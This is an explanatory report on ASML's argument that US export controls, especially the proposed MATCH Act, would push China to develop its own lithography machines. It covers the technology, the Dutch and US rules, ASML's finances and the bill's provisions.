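# ASML's warning that US export controls push China to build its own chipmaking machines

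## Chipmaking machines and the rules on selling them to China

The Dutch company ASML makes lithography machines, which use light to print circuit patterns onto silicon wafers. In autumn 2026 its chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, warned that export controls harsh enough to leave China without hope would push it to double or triple its efforts to build such machines itself. The US Congress was then considering the MATCH Act, a bill that would make allied countries match American controls on chipmaking equipment or have Washington impose them. *阿斯麦CEO耍心机* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 观察者网 (Guancha) that carried Fouquet's remarks, reported on 28 November that Congress was still discussing whether to add the bill to the annual defence policy act.

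China has never been able to buy ASML's best machines, which use extreme ultraviolet light (EUV). The dispute is over the next class down, immersion deep ultraviolet (immersion DUV) machines, which use light of a longer wavelength. ASML can still sell some of these to China. Whether the law restricts a particular immersion machine depends mostly on how accurately it lines up one layer of a chip with the next.

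### How a machine prints a layer

A chip is a stack of patterned layers. To make each layer, a chip factory, or fab, coats a wafer with resist, a light-sensitive film, and loads it into a lithography machine. The machine sends light through a mask that carries the pattern, shrinks the image, and exposes a small rectangle of the wafer. Then it moves the wafer and exposes the next rectangle.

According to the product tables of Nikon, ASML's Japanese rival, the optics on its immersion machines shrink the pattern fourfold, and each exposure covers a rectangle of at most 26 by 33 millimetres. The newest model handles at least 280 wafers an hour at 96 exposures each, or more than seven exposures a second. Two machines of that model align patterns to within 2.1 nanometres of each other, about two millionths of a millimetre. Engineers call this alignment error overlay, and it is important in the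 export rules.

Chipmakers also use deposition machines, which lay down the thin films of metal, insulator or semiconductor that make up the chip. Etching machines remove the material that the resist leaves bare after exposure and developing. Inspection machines look for defects and check whether the patterns are in the right place. The large suppliers of this equipment include Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in the United States and Tokyo Electron in Japan. Asia is the main market for all four, according to *Asia to remain center of chip industry despite West's push*, an article from Singapore's Economic Development Board on Fouquet's views.

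### The resolution formula

How fine a pattern a lithography machine can print follows from a short equation, the Rayleigh criterion, which ASML uses to explain its own product range:

smallest half-pitch = k1 × wavelength / numerical aperture

The half-pitch is half the distance from one line to the next in a dense row of parallel lines. The numerical aperture measures how much light the optics can collect and focus. The factor k1 stands for everything else in the process, including the resist, the mask and how the mask is lit. Engineers have spent decades lowering k1, but it cannot go below 0.25.

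Immersion DUV machines use light of 193 nanometres and have a numerical aperture of 1.35. EUV machines use light of 13.5 nanometres and, in the version that most fabs run, have a numerical aperture of 0.33. With realistic values of k1, the formula gives:

- immersion DUV: 0.28 × 193 / 1.35 ≈ 40 nanometres
- EUV: 0.32 × 13.5 / 0.33 ≈ 13 nanometres

EUV light has a wavelength about 14 times shorter than the light in immersion DUV machines, but EUV optics have only a quarter of the numerical aperture, a measure of the range of angles over which they collect light. As a result, EUV machines can print features about three times smaller.

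The immersion machine also has little room left to improve. ASML's *Light and lasers* gives 38 nanometres as the smallest feature this light can print, which implies a k1 of about 0.27. Even at the physical limit of 0.25, the smallest feature would be just under 36 nanometres. EUV has more room to improve, and ASML's newest EUV machines raise the numerical aperture to 0.55, which brings the resolution down to 8 nanometres.

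Chipmakers use names like "7 nanometre" that no longer measure anything on the chip. The tightest wiring on a typical 7-nanometre chip has a half-pitch of around 20 nanometres, which an EUV machine can print in one exposure. An immersion machine cannot, so a fab with only immersion machines must split the layer into several interleaved exposures, a technique called multi-patterning. Each extra exposure has to land between the lines of the one before, which requires precise overlay, the alignment of one exposure with another.

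"Immersion" refers to a layer of water between the last lens and the wafer. In air, no lens can have a numerical aperture above 1, and older "dry" machines stay below that. Nikon's best dry machine for 193-nanometre light has an aperture of 0.92 and prints features of 65 nanometres. In 2003 ASML developed a way to pass the light through water. According to ASML's *Lenses and mirrors*, this raised the aperture to 1.35 without changing the wavelength.

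Nikon also makes immersion machines. On paper they match ASML's in wavelength of light, numerical aperture (1.35) and resolution (38 nanometres). A Dutch ban on selling immersion machines to China therefore does little unless Japan has one too.

### Why only ASML makes EUV machines

Only ASML sells EUV machines, which are hard to build partly because no lamp or ordinary laser produces EUV light in useful amounts. ASML's machines fire droplets of molten tin, each about 25 microns across, through a vacuum at 70 metres a second. A weak laser pulse flattens each droplet, and a stronger one turns it into a plasma that gives off EUV light. The machine repeats this 50,000 times a second.

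Most materials, including glass, absorb EUV light, so the machine has to steer the beam with mirrors instead of lenses. Each mirror has more than 100 thin layers, chosen to reflect as much EUV light as possible, and is smooth to less than the thickness of an atom. ASML says that if a mirror were as large as Germany, its highest bump would be a millimetre tall. The German optics company ZEISS makes these mirrors and has made the optics for all of ASML's lithography machines since the late 1980s.

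According to ASML's *EUV lithography systems*, the company spent more than €6 billion on EUV research over 17 years and bought Cymer, a specialist in light sources, to speed up the work. Buying Cymer, which is based in San Diego, helped make EUV possible. It also gave ASML a large American operation and put a good deal of American technology in its machines, which is part of the reason the US government can claim a say over what a Dutch company sells to Chinese companies.

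A fab with EUV machines uses them for the most intricate layers and still prints the rest with DUV machines of various ages. ASML expects chipmakers to need both types for many years. ASML's *DUV lithography systems* calls the immersion models the "workhorses of the industry". A country that lost access to them would have trouble making both advanced chips and ordinary ones for cars and appliances.

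### How the controls work

An export control is a rule that bans a sale abroad or requires a government licence for it. Most of the rules on chipmaking machines require a licence. Officials may decide applications case by case, or they may follow a policy of denial, under which they routinely refuse applications and the licence rule works as a ban.

The Netherlands controls exports of EUV machines under the common European list of goods with both civilian and military uses. Immersion machines were not on that list, so the Dutch government wrote a national regulation to cover them. Baker McKenzie's *The Netherlands to introduce supplemental export controls for advanced semiconductor production equipment* (2023), a note from an international law firm, explains that a company must apply to Dutch Customs for a licence before shipping a listed machine from the Netherlands to anywhere outside the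 European Union. The regulation names no target country. Its text, published in the official gazette as Staatscourant's *Regeling geavanceerde productieapparatuur voor halfgeleiders* (2023), covers software and technology as well as hardware. It also allows the government, for reasons of foreign or security policy, to reconsider a licence it has already granted.

American law reaches further, because it can apply to goods that never touch American soil. Three parts of it matter here.

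The Entity List is the US Commerce Department's register of foreign companies and institutes that it considers a risk to national security or foreign policy. Anyone supplying a listed organisation with goods under US jurisdiction needs a licence, and the department's policy is to refuse licences for many of the Chinese organisations on the list. The department added Huawei, the telecoms and chip design company, in 2019 and SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, in December 2020.

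The Foreign Direct Product Rule extends US jurisdiction to some goods made abroad with American technology or software, or in plants that depend on American equipment. Since almost every fab and toolmaker in the world uses American technology, software or equipment, the rule can apply very widely, and Washington has to decide each time how broadly to apply it.

US rules on sales to China can also apply to a machine made abroad because it contains American parts and software. Normally these must make up more than 25 per cent of the machine's value, but for certain lithography machines the United States has cut that threshold to zero, so a single American component is enough.

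### What China could buy, 2019 to 2025

The Dutch government blocked EUV machines first, withholding from 2019 the licence that ASML needed to deliver one to a Chinese customer. It acted under American pressure and has never allowed such a delivery, according to a Reuters report (XM, *Dutch government retakes export control over two ASML tools from US*). Fortune (2023) attributes the block to the machines' potential military uses. Chinese customers could still buy immersion machines freely.

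On 7 October 2022 the United States introduced much broader rules that restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment to make them. The rules required a licence to supply Chinese fabs that produced logic chips of roughly the 14-nanometre generation or better, or memory chips above set thresholds. Americans also needed a licence to help such a fab, wherever the equipment came from. But the rules did not stop ASML from shipping immersion machines from the Netherlands, and Washington spent the following months asking the Dutch and Japanese governments to close that gap. Reports of a deal between the three countries emerged at the end of January 2023, as Fortune noted. Japan announced its own restrictions on 23 May 2023, according to Global Trade Alert's *Netherlands* page.

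The Dutch rule followed on 30 June 2023 and took effect on 1 September. The Dutch government's *Government publishes additional export measures for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment* (2023) presented it as precise and country-neutral. In lithography, it covered the NXT:2000i and every later immersion model. ASML said at the time, in a statement reposted by TechPowerUp, that the government would judge applications case by case and that its other DUV machines needed no Dutch licence. A letter to parliament, available on the Dutch government's publications site, Officiële bekendmakingen, shows that the cabinet also counted deposition among the technologies in which the Netherlands leads.

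All immersion machines print about the same half-pitch in a single exposure, so the regulation uses overlay rather than resolution to separate the NXT:2000i from its predecessors. It covers immersion machines that can place successive patterns to within 1.5 nanometres of each other on the same machine, which is accurate enough to make multi-patterning practical at high volume.

That left the older NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i, which the United States restricted on its own on 17 October 2023. It set the American-content threshold at zero for immersion machines with an overlay between 1.5 and 2.4 nanometres bound for fabs that make advanced chips. ASML's *Statement regarding partial revocation export license* (2024) described the effect as a restriction on some immersion machines "for a limited number of advanced production facilities". Chinese fabs that made older kinds of chips could still order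 an NXT:1980i.

The same statement, dated 1 January 2024, said that the Dutch government had partly revoked a licence for shipments of the NXT:2050i and NXT:2100i in 2023. This affected a small number of Chinese customers, and ASML expected no material effect on its results for the year. It had already told Chinese buyers not to count on deliveries of these newer models from the start of 2024.

In September 2024 the Dutch took back control of export licensing for the older pair. The Dutch government's *The Netherlands expands export control measure for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment* (2024) announced a licence requirement from 7 September, and the trade minister, Reinette Klever, gave security as the reason. ASML's *Statement regarding Dutch government's updated export license requirement* (2024) named the two models, the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i, and called the measure a technical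 change. The American rule's zero threshold does not apply if the exporting country itself controls exports of the machine, so once the Netherlands had listed both models, ASML applied to The Hague for its licences instead of to Washington. The Dutch rule is formally wider, since it applies to every shipment outside the European Union, while the American one applied only to shipments to advanced fabs. But ASML left its financial forecasts unchanged, which suggests that it expected the Dutch to keep approving most of the shipments that the American rule had not restricted.

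The last large package of US controls in this period came on 2 December 2024. The Commerce Department added 140 names to the Entity List, many of them Chinese toolmakers and fabs, and extended the controls to two dozen more types of chipmaking equipment. It also wrote new versions of the Foreign Direct Product Rule to cover such equipment when it came from third countries, but exempted exports from about thirty countries, including the Netherlands and Japan. The department had claimed the power to block ASML's sales but chose not to use it for the time being. The MATCH Act's backers want to change this arrangement.

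The Dutch government has since amended its regulation twice. An amendment in Staatscourant (2025) of 15 January extended the licence requirement to more measuring and inspection equipment. Another, in Staatscourant (2025) of 24 November, revised the regulation again and repealed a separate set of supplementary controls.

### What ASML may sell and service in late 2026

For lithography machines, these rules leave the following position.

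| Machine | Finest half-pitch in one exposure | Sale to China |
|---|---|---|
| EUV (NXE and EXE series) | 13 and 8 nm | The Dutch government has never allowed it |
| Immersion DUV, NXT:2000i and later | about 38 nm | Needs a Dutch licence; ASML told buyers not to expect deliveries from 2024 |
| Immersion DUV, NXT:1970i and 1980i | about 38 nm | Needs a Dutch licence; open in practice to fabs that make less advanced chips |
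| Dry DUV and older types | 65 nm and coarser | Not among the machines for which ASML has said it needs a Dutch licence |

The NXT:1980i is the most important machine here. ASML still makes a version of it, the NXT:1980Fi, for what it calls "mid-critical" layers, which need good resolution but not the best overlay. ASML's sales to China are still large. *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive* (Zhang, 2026), an October article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, reported that ASML expected China to provide about 20 per cent of its total sales for the year.

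The lithography machines that Chinese fabs already own cannot run for long without their maker's support. The light pulses warm the optics and distort them by nanometres, which is enough to spoil chips, so thousands of small actuators must keep correcting the position of the lenses. Parts wear out, and the software needs updates. Servicing can also improve a machine. ASML sells upgrade packages for its immersion range and advertises that with them "any NXT system can be upgraded to the latest technology". A rule that covered only new machines would still allow such upgrades, which may be one reason the Dutch regulation lists software and technology alongside the hardware.

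In September 2024 the Dutch foreign ministry confirmed that ASML needs a licence to supply spare parts and software updates for any machine in China that the export controls now cover, even one sold before the controls existed. That includes the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i. The ministry indicated that it was not planning further limits on servicing, according to *ASML needs licence to service some equipment in China, Dutch government says*, a Reuters report in the American Journal of Transportation. ASML can therefore keep servicing these machines as long as the Dutch government grants the licences. The MATCH Act, as described in October in IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026), would bar the company from selling or servicing chip machines in China. The bill would therefore affect equipment that Chinese fabs bought legally years ago.

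## ASML's case and its stake in the Chinese market

ASML's main objection to the MATCH Act is that the bill would speed up China's work on its own lithography machines. Its executives said this publicly at least three times in autumn 2026. ASML earns billions of euros a year from the sales the bill would stop, so it has a motive to argue this whether or not it is true.

### What Fouquet and Dassen said

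Fouquet gave an interview to the Financial Times in late September, which RT en Español, the Spanish service of the Russian state broadcaster, reported on 28 September in *Las sanciones de EE.UU. solo harán a China más fuerte* (2026). He accepted that governments may have legitimate reasons to restrict some technology. But he said that restricting too much creates desperation, and desperate people develop a huge appetite for speeding up their own technology. They may eventually become strong competitors, which is the opposite of what the governments wanted.

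A day later, the Chinese service of the Russian news agency Sputnik (俄罗斯卫星通讯社) carried the same interview as *阿斯麦公司总裁：对技术出口施加过度限制将使中国更加强大* (2026). In this version, Fouquet says that excessive limits make people feel there is no hope. On this view, Chinese companies can live with some limits as long as they can still expect to buy something useful.

In these quotations, Fouquet did not say when a Chinese rival would arrive, and he called it strong, not uncontrollable. Amprazis's *ASML* (2026), a 6 October report on the Greek site Techmaniacs, makes the same points in very similar terms, so it probably draws on the Financial Times interview rather than a separate speech.

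Roger Dassen, ASML's finance chief, was blunter on 14 October, when the company published its third-quarter results. He called the bill a terrible idea that would be counterproductive and accelerate China's own development, according to 申 (2026), in *阿斯麦称美国反华法案“是个糟糕的主意”，专家：其高层表态凸显美国与盟友矛盾日益激化*, an article from the Chinese newspaper 环球时报. In Nieuws.nl's *ASML kritisch op Amerikaans exportverbod* (2026), a report from the Dutch news agency ANP, Dassen said that the technology in dispute was eleven years old and that China was already importing considerable quantities of 3- and 4-nanometre chips. He thought the bill might even lead Chinese companies to copy Western technology illegally sooner than they otherwise would. He hoped that American politicians would see this after the November midterm elections.

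On 25 November, Fouquet said on *Future Proof*, a programme from the news company Semafor, that China would double or triple its efforts if it lost hope. 凤凰网's *ASML CEO富凯：我们注重商业信誉！彻查全球314台EUV光刻机后无一台在中国大陆* (2026), an article on the Chinese portal Phoenix, reports that he also said controls should protect the most advanced technology without shutting a whole country out of the supply chain. He added that ASML had held close to 100 per cent of the Chinese lithography market for nearly thirty years, and that a complete ban on DUV machines could weaken that position.

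The market-share figure is probably a little too high. The Japanese companies Nikon and Canon also sell lithography machines in China, so Fouquet may have meant only the more advanced machines. Even so, the figure complicates his warning, which is a forecast. China has been unable to buy EUV machines since 2019, but by Fouquet's own account Chinese toolmakers have not yet taken a noticeable share of the market from ASML.

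### How a ban could create a competitor

A Chinese fab that can buy an immersion machine from ASML has little reason to try a Chinese prototype. Its income depends on yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work, and a machine with slightly worse overlay can spoil many wafers before anyone traces the fault. But Chinese toolmakers need fabs to use their machines, because a new lithography machine becomes reliable only after engineers have run it in a working fab and fixed what goes wrong. Each ASML machine that a Chinese fab buys therefore deprives a local rival of that experience as well as the revenue.

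Under a ban, the fab could no longer buy from ASML, so it would buy the best Chinese machine available, even a poor one, and help the maker improve it. Governments often protect their own young industries from imports in this way, but here a foreign government would be providing the protection. With no prospect of imports, Beijing would also have reason to put more money and engineers into the problem. If that worked, the toolmaker would eventually have a machine that Chinese fabs would choose on its merits, and it could start to compete with ASML abroad.

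Western governments would also lose some control over who can buy chipmaking machines. They can restrict an ASML machine because it ships from the Netherlands and contains American parts. A Chinese machine made from Chinese parts would need neither a Dutch nor an American licence, and Beijing could let its makers sell it to anyone. Fouquet spoke only of strong competitors, but the loss of control ought to worry the bill's supporters more, since they have no particular reason to protect ASML's market share.

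The weakest part of Fouquet's argument is probably its assumption that a ban would make China work harder on lithography than it already does. If Beijing is already spending as much as its engineers can usefully absorb, a ban would add little. Extra effort also may not produce a machine much sooner, because money cannot quickly buy the decades of practice behind the optics that ZEISS makes for ASML. If either is true, the ban would deprive China of good machines, and a Chinese rival to them would arrive only slightly sooner.

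Dassen's point about copying is strong because Chinese fabs rely on ASML to service their machines. IO+ reports that more than 300 DUV machines may now be running in those fabs. A fab that took one apart today would risk losing ASML's engineers, parts and software for the rest. If Washington ended servicing, that deterrent would disappear, and a machine that had stopped for lack of a spare part would be an obvious one to dismantle. According to IO+, critics of the bill expect Chinese chipmakers to take their machines apart, modify them and copy them.

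Trade has not kept ASML's secrets safe, however. Fortune (2024) reported that Peter Wennink, Fouquet's predecessor, had to complain to high-ranking Chinese politicians to protect the company's intellectual property. ASML was selling to China on a large scale at the time. And an engineer who dismantles a machine can see what the parts look like but can't learn from them how to polish a lens to the same accuracy.

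His remark about imported chips is less persuasive. China can buy products that contain 3- and 4-nanometre chips, which are more advanced than anything an immersion machine can make economically. But a foreign supplier or government can stop those deliveries at any time, while a lithography machine inside a Chinese fab keeps making chips for as long as someone can keep it running. A government that wants to limit what China can produce itself may be content to let it import finished chips.

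### Selling machines a generation behind

Fouquet accepts that ASML should not sell China its best machines. According to 凤凰网, he proposes to keep selling it equipment more than ten years behind the frontier, which would preserve what he calls a generation gap. Chinese fabs would have machines good enough to run a business, ASML would keep its customers, and the most advanced chips would be made elsewhere.

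The NXT:1980i fits this description if judged by age, and Dassen's figure of eleven years presumably refers to it. As ASML releases better machines, the ones it can sell to China under this policy could also improve, while staying some years behind. A Chinese toolmaker would then have to compete with a proven machine whose development ASML paid for long ago, and which gets cheaper to make as ASML gains experience. Fouquet's policy relies on this competition keeping the market hard to enter.

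The policy also requires the withheld machines to stay out of China. American officials had questioned whether ASML had exported EUV machines there in breach of the rules. The company answered with a list of its equipment which, according to 凤凰网, showed 314 EUV machines in operation worldwide, 26 retired and none in mainland China. Fouquet said ASML knows where each machine is and how it is running. His claim is believable because an EUV machine fills a room and needs constant attention from its maker.

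A more serious problem is that a machine's age is a poor measure of what it can do. With multi-patterning, an old immersion machine can print features meant for a newer one, though at a higher cost and a lower yield. IO+ reports that Chinese engineers have made advanced chips this way, including Huawei's Ascend AI chips. A machine ten years behind may therefore produce a chip only five years behind. An official who cares about AI chips would measure the gap in chips, and might find it much too small.

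Fouquet's reasoning also seems to apply to the ban he accepts. If a complete cut-off makes China desperate enough to develop competitors, the EUV ban should have been producing a Chinese EUV industry since 2019. RT en Español says the ban has pushed Huawei to lead the development of domestic systems. Fouquet could answer that EUV is so difficult that China will fail for many years however desperate it is, while work on immersion DUV would succeed sooner. By that reasoning, governments should withhold only the machines China cannot soon copy. This rule is coherent and fits what Fouquet has said about EUV elsewhere, but it makes the case for selling depend much more on how difficult each technology is for Chinese engineers than on hope or despair.

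### When a buyer would switch

An invented example shows how the threat of a cut-off could change what a Chinese fab buys. Suppose that an imported machine is worth 100 a year to the fab as long as ASML can service it, and nothing once a government has stopped the servicing. A Chinese machine is worth 70 a year whatever foreign governments do. If the fab thinks the chance of a cut-off is *p*, the imported machine is worth on average:

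100 × (1 − p)

This drops below 70 when *p* passes 30 per cent, and from that point the fab does better with the Chinese machine. If the Chinese state adds a subsidy of 20 a year, the Chinese machine is worth 90 to the fab, which will switch once the chance of a cut-off passes 10 per cent.

The result depends heavily on how good the Chinese machine is:

| Value of the Chinese machine | Subsidy | The fab switches when the chance of a cut-off passes |
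|---|---|---|
| 70 | 0 | 30% |
| 70 | 20 | 10% |
| 80 | 0 | 20% |
| 20 | 0 | 80% |
| 20 | 20 | 60% |

The fab has to consider the whole period in which it will use the machine, not just the law on the day of purchase. Even if it expects only a 5 per cent chance of a cut-off each year, the chance that ASML can still service the machine after seven years is about 70 per cent. By then the imported machine's expected value has fallen to that of the Chinese one.

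Past controls may therefore have done much of the damage already. Since 2022 the United States has written new rules almost every year, and the Dutch government has partly revoked a licence it had already granted. Suppose these events have raised a fab's estimate to 35 per cent, and it has begun to buy Chinese machines worth 70. Its engineers help the toolmaker find faults, and after a few years the machines are worth 80. If relations with Washington then improve and the estimate falls to 25 per cent, an imported machine is worth 75. That would have been enough to bring the fab back to ASML when the Chinese machine was worth 70, but now the fab stays with its Chinese supplier, even though the fear that made it switch has eased.

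This supports Fouquet's view that restrictions can produce a competitor. But if most Chinese buyers have already passed the point at which they would switch, the MATCH Act would change few of their plans, and Congress could deny them ASML's machines with little further harm. The bill would harm ASML's position most if buyers had almost reached that point.

Dropping the bill would not be enough to reassure Chinese fabs either. They would have to believe that no later Congress would pass something similar, and that the Dutch government would keep renewing ASML's licences. Neither government can easily bind its successors. Fouquet's generation gap likewise reassures Chinese buyers only if they expect the line to stay roughly where it is. ASML could also reduce the risk by, for instance, letting Chinese fabs build up large stocks of spare parts. If a machine were still worth 40 a year after a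 cut-off, the threshold would rise from 30 to 50 per cent. But governments that wanted a cut-off to hurt would be unlikely to allow such stockpiles.

The threat of a ban on servicing also gives a fab reason to avoid imported machines, whereas the threat of a ban on new sales gives it reason to buy as many as it can before the ban starts, if it expects ASML to keep servicing them. The MATCH Act threatens both bans. Strong Chinese buying in recent years suggests that fear of a sales ban has had more influence so far, or that the fabs had no good Chinese machine to buy.

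The example's value of 70 for a local machine is almost certainly too high for immersion machines today. If Chinese fabs buy nearly all their advanced lithography from ASML, the local alternative must be worth far less to them, perhaps 20, and they would stay with ASML until a cut-off was close to certain. Under a complete ban they could no longer buy from ASML, so even a machine worth 20 would have customers. The example therefore supports Fouquet's warning about a total ban more than it supports any general claim that each tightening of the rules drives buyers away.

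### What ASML could lose

China brought in about a third of ASML's sales in 2025, and the company expects about 20 per cent for 2026. Total sales are growing so quickly that the drop in share exaggerates the drop in money. ASML forecasts sales of €44–45 billion for the year, about 36 per cent more than in 2025 at the midpoint, according to 金融界's *阿斯麦三季度净销售额116.62亿欧元创新高，连续第三个季度上调全年营收展望* (2026), a report on a Chinese financial site. These figures imply roughly the following:

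| | 2025 | 2026 (expected) |
|---|---|---|
| Total sales | €33 billion | €44–45 billion |
| Sales to China | €11 billion | €9 billion |
| Sales to the rest of the world | €22 billion | €36 billion |

ASML's Chinese sales would thus fall by just under a fifth, while its sales elsewhere would grow by more than 60 per cent. In October 2025, Fouquet had prepared investors for this drop, saying he expected Chinese sales to "decline significantly" from a very strong 2024 and 2025 (Taipei Times, 2025).

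China's share varies widely from quarter to quarter. It rose from 27 per cent in the second quarter of 2025 to 42 per cent in the third, as Taipei Times reported. In 2026 it was 14 per cent in the second quarter and 23 per cent in the third, and sales to China more than doubled between the two, according to 申. One quarter is therefore weak evidence of whether Chinese buyers are turning away. Fouquet expects new Chinese fabs to support demand in 2027 and beyond, as Zhang reported from the October results call. One would expect him to tell investors this, but it also means that ASML does not expect Chinese machines to displace its own in the next year or so, provided it can keep selling.

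Estimates of what the MATCH Act would cost ASML differ widely. People usually cite $1 billion to $1.5 billion in service revenue, while IO+ gives a figure of up to $9 billion in Chinese sales, which is close to everything ASML sells in China in a year. J.P. Morgan's estimate, a cut of about 10 per cent in 2028 revenue, is between the two.

Much of the difference depends on whether ASML could sell the same machines to someone else, and in 2026 it probably could sell many of them. Because of the AI boom, the company cannot make machines as fast as its customers want them, and some have already approached it about orders for 2029 and 2030. ASML had planned to raise its capacity for immersion machines and for standard EUV machines by about 30 per cent each in 2027, according to 金融界. *ASML posts record quarter as AI demand outpaces expansion plans* (Gore-Langton, 2026) mentions a possible further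 increase of 30 per cent in 2028. Even these increases would not meet demand in either year, according to *ASML weighs more capacity after a record €11.7 billion quarter* (Nordqvist, 2026).

ASML would lose little more than its Chinese service business if other chipmakers bought every immersion machine it could no longer send to China, and nearly the full $9 billion if they bought none. The actual loss would depend on demand for these machines outside China, which is less clear than demand for EUV. ASML would also find the lost business harder to replace once the boom ended.

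Chinese customers matter more to ASML's profit than their share of sales suggests. They buy mostly immersion machines, which Dassen said earn "a very good gross margin" on an earnings call reproduced by SemiWiki, apparently from October 2025. He told analysts that losing Chinese business would lower the company's overall margin, although more EUV sales would raise it again. Servicing and upgrades are valuable too. trend's *ASML erzielt Rekordumsatz im dritten Quartal* (2026), a report from the Austrian news agency APA, says that upgrades to installed machines did surprisingly well in the third quarter of 2026. The MATCH Act would end servicing and upgrades in China, along with sales of new machines.

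A ban could in principle also help a future Chinese rival catch up by leaving ASML with less money for research. But ASML can afford to lose its Chinese sales in 2026, and the loss would probably not cripple its research. At the company's average gross margin of about 56 per cent, €9 billion in Chinese sales yields around €5 billion before research and overheads. ASML spends about the same on research each year. ASML's *Q2 2026 financial results* (2026) gives research costs of €1.3 billion for the quarter, or 14 per cent of sales, which comes to a little over €5 billion a year. ASML would not have to cut research by nearly that much, because without any Chinese sales it would still have a gross profit of about €20 billion, nearly four times its research bill. In the third quarter alone it made a net profit of almost €5 billion.

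Fouquet's warning is weak evidence that a ban would have the effect he describes, because ASML would want to keep selling even if he was wrong. But he also has an interest in judging the threat correctly, since a Chinese competitor would cost ASML far more over time than a year or two of lost sales. Investors already worry about one. Techmaniacs, the site that published Amprazis, reported that ASML's shares fell 7 per cent in July on news that China had begun to produce DUV machines. If ASML's managers believed that their own sales were speeding up such a rival, they would have a commercial reason to sell less. They might still keep selling, because the revenue arrives this year and a serious competitor might not appear until after they retire.

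### Earlier warnings from ASML

ASML was making this argument long before the MATCH Act. In January 2023, while Washington was pressing the Dutch and Japanese governments to limit DUV sales, Wennink told Bloomberg that China would develop the machines itself if it could not buy them, though this would take time. Almost four years later, ASML still expects to earn around €9 billion in China in a single year. This does not refute Wennink, who gave no date, but it shows that a warning like his can go years without a clear test.

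Wennink grew more outspoken after he retired in 2024. That July he told Dutch radio that the US-China chip war was about ideology. Fortune reported that he also complained that officials in Washington had come to think of him as a "friend" of China, though he considered himself a friend to his customers and suppliers.

Fouquet took over from him that spring, and at first he used different arguments. At a Citi conference in New York in September 2024, he said that the American campaign had become more "economically motivated". *ASML CEO calls out US export curbs as “economically motivated”* (van Gerven, 2024) quotes him as saying that the national security case "is getting harder and harder" to make. He hoped that resistance from allied countries would lead to a stable compromise. In October he told Bloomberg that he expected more American pressure, and he asked what was right for the Netherlands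 and for Europe (*ASML Chief Sees US Pushing for More China Chip Restrictions*, Bloomberg Government, 2024).

At the same New York conference, Fouquet argued that the existing restrictions were slowing Chinese progress in chipmaking, as Sterling (2024) reported for Reuters in *ASML CEO*. That December he went further, telling the Dutch newspaper NRC that the ban on EUV exports would leave China's chip industry 10 to 15 years behind, according to the market research firm TrendForce (2024). Both statements are harder to reconcile with his later warning, and the second implies that at least one complete ban had worked for a long time.

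The two positions can both be right, because a ban may slow China's chipmakers for a decade by denying them good machines and speed up its toolmakers over the same decade by giving them customers. Whether the ban is worthwhile then depends on how much one values a delay now compared with a stronger rival later. Someone who expects the next few years of AI development to be decisive might accept that tradeoff, but ASML would not, because it hopes to be selling lithography machines in the 2040s.

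In Antwerp in May 2026, Fouquet warned that tighter curbs would push China towards making competing machines, Global Times reported. He also said that the chip market would be short of supply for the foreseeable future. Yet in the same month he told the technology site TechCrunch that "no one is coming for us", in an interview that AIChief's *ASML CEO Christophe Fouquet* republished. He was probably referring to EUV machines, since he had told the German newspaper Handelsblatt in 2024 that China would struggle to recreate them. But a Chinese company could hurt ASML in China with a decent immersion machine, even without EUV.

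## The case in Congress for tighter controls

The MATCH Act's supporters in Congress expect China to try to build its own chipmaking machines whether or not ASML keeps selling to it, and they want to slow China's production of AI chips in the meantime. By 5 December 2026, leaders of both chambers had agreed to put the bill into the annual defence policy act, but Congress had not yet voted on the final text.

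### Why supporters want to control the machines

Training and running AI models takes enormous computing power. The United States and its allies lead China in computing power because they have better chips and better chipmaking machines, according to the Vandenberg Coalition's *PRIMER* (2026), a briefing from a foreign policy group that backs the bill.

Supporters value that lead mostly for military reasons. The bill's opening section describes AI as "transforming military affairs and the balance of power". It also names Chinese chipmakers, including Huawei and SMIC, as crucial to Military-Civil Fusion, Beijing's policy of sharing technology between civilian companies and the armed forces. Michael Baumgartner, the Republican from Washington state who introduced the bill in the House, said in the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances MATCH Act* (2026) that China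 intends to dominate the technologies behind the economy and national defence.

Machines are easier to control than chips. A smuggler can send chips through intermediaries, as The Next Web notes, but a lithography machine needs servicing by its maker's engineers for years. FDD Action (2026), a Washington advocacy group, calls DUV machines "the single most controllable choke point in China's AI supply chain". It expects that ending this servicing could make Huawei's existing machines obsolete within a few years.

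Supporters also complain that allied companies can do business in China that American companies can't. Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA can't service equipment in Chinese fabs that make advanced chips, while ASML and Tokyo Electron still can, according to *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, an analysis in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology. The US government tightened its own rules first and expected the allies to follow, and many in Congress think they have had enough time to do so.

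ChinaTalk says servicing tools in China brings in as much as 25 per cent of an allied company's total income. That can't be right for ASML in 2026, since the company expects all its business in China, including new machines, to bring in only about 20 per cent of sales. The gap in the controls is that Dutch officials approve some sales and servicing that American officials would refuse. ASML sells its own machines, so the Vandenberg Coalition is wrong to describe the problem as allies buying American technology and reselling it to China.

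### What the bill would require

Baumgartner introduced the House bill on 2 April 2026 with ten co-sponsors, five from each party. Its original text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026), is the strictest version and the easiest to follow.

Within 60 days of the bill becoming law, the Commerce and State departments would have to give Congress a list of equipment and a list of Chinese facilities. Equipment would go on the list if neither China nor any other "country of concern", such as Russia or Iran, makes something comparable in high volume. Officials would have no choice about immersion machines, because the bill lists all of them "regardless of overlay or other performance characteristics". This would remove the overlay distinction that lets ASML keep selling the NXT:1980i.

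The list of facilities would include Chinese plants that make advanced chips and any plant that belongs, or has ever belonged, to SMIC, Huawei, the contract chipmaker Hua Hong, or the memory makers CXMT and YMTC. It would also include every Chinese maker of chipmaking equipment, and companies that have joint ventures or research agreements with any of these. The bill exempts plants that foreign companies already own and run in China.

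American diplomats would start talks with the allies as soon as the bill became law. They would ask each allied government for two things:

- a policy of denial for selling or servicing listed equipment anywhere in China
- a policy of denial for supplying or servicing a much wider range of goods at the listed facilities

A Chinese fab that makes only simple chips for cars would therefore lose access to new immersion machines and to ASML's help with its old ones, and SMIC would lose far more.

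The allies would have 150 days to adopt these controls. By then, officials would have to certify that every allied supplier country had done so, or send Congress the names of those that had not. The United States would claim jurisdiction over exports from any country named and impose the controls itself.

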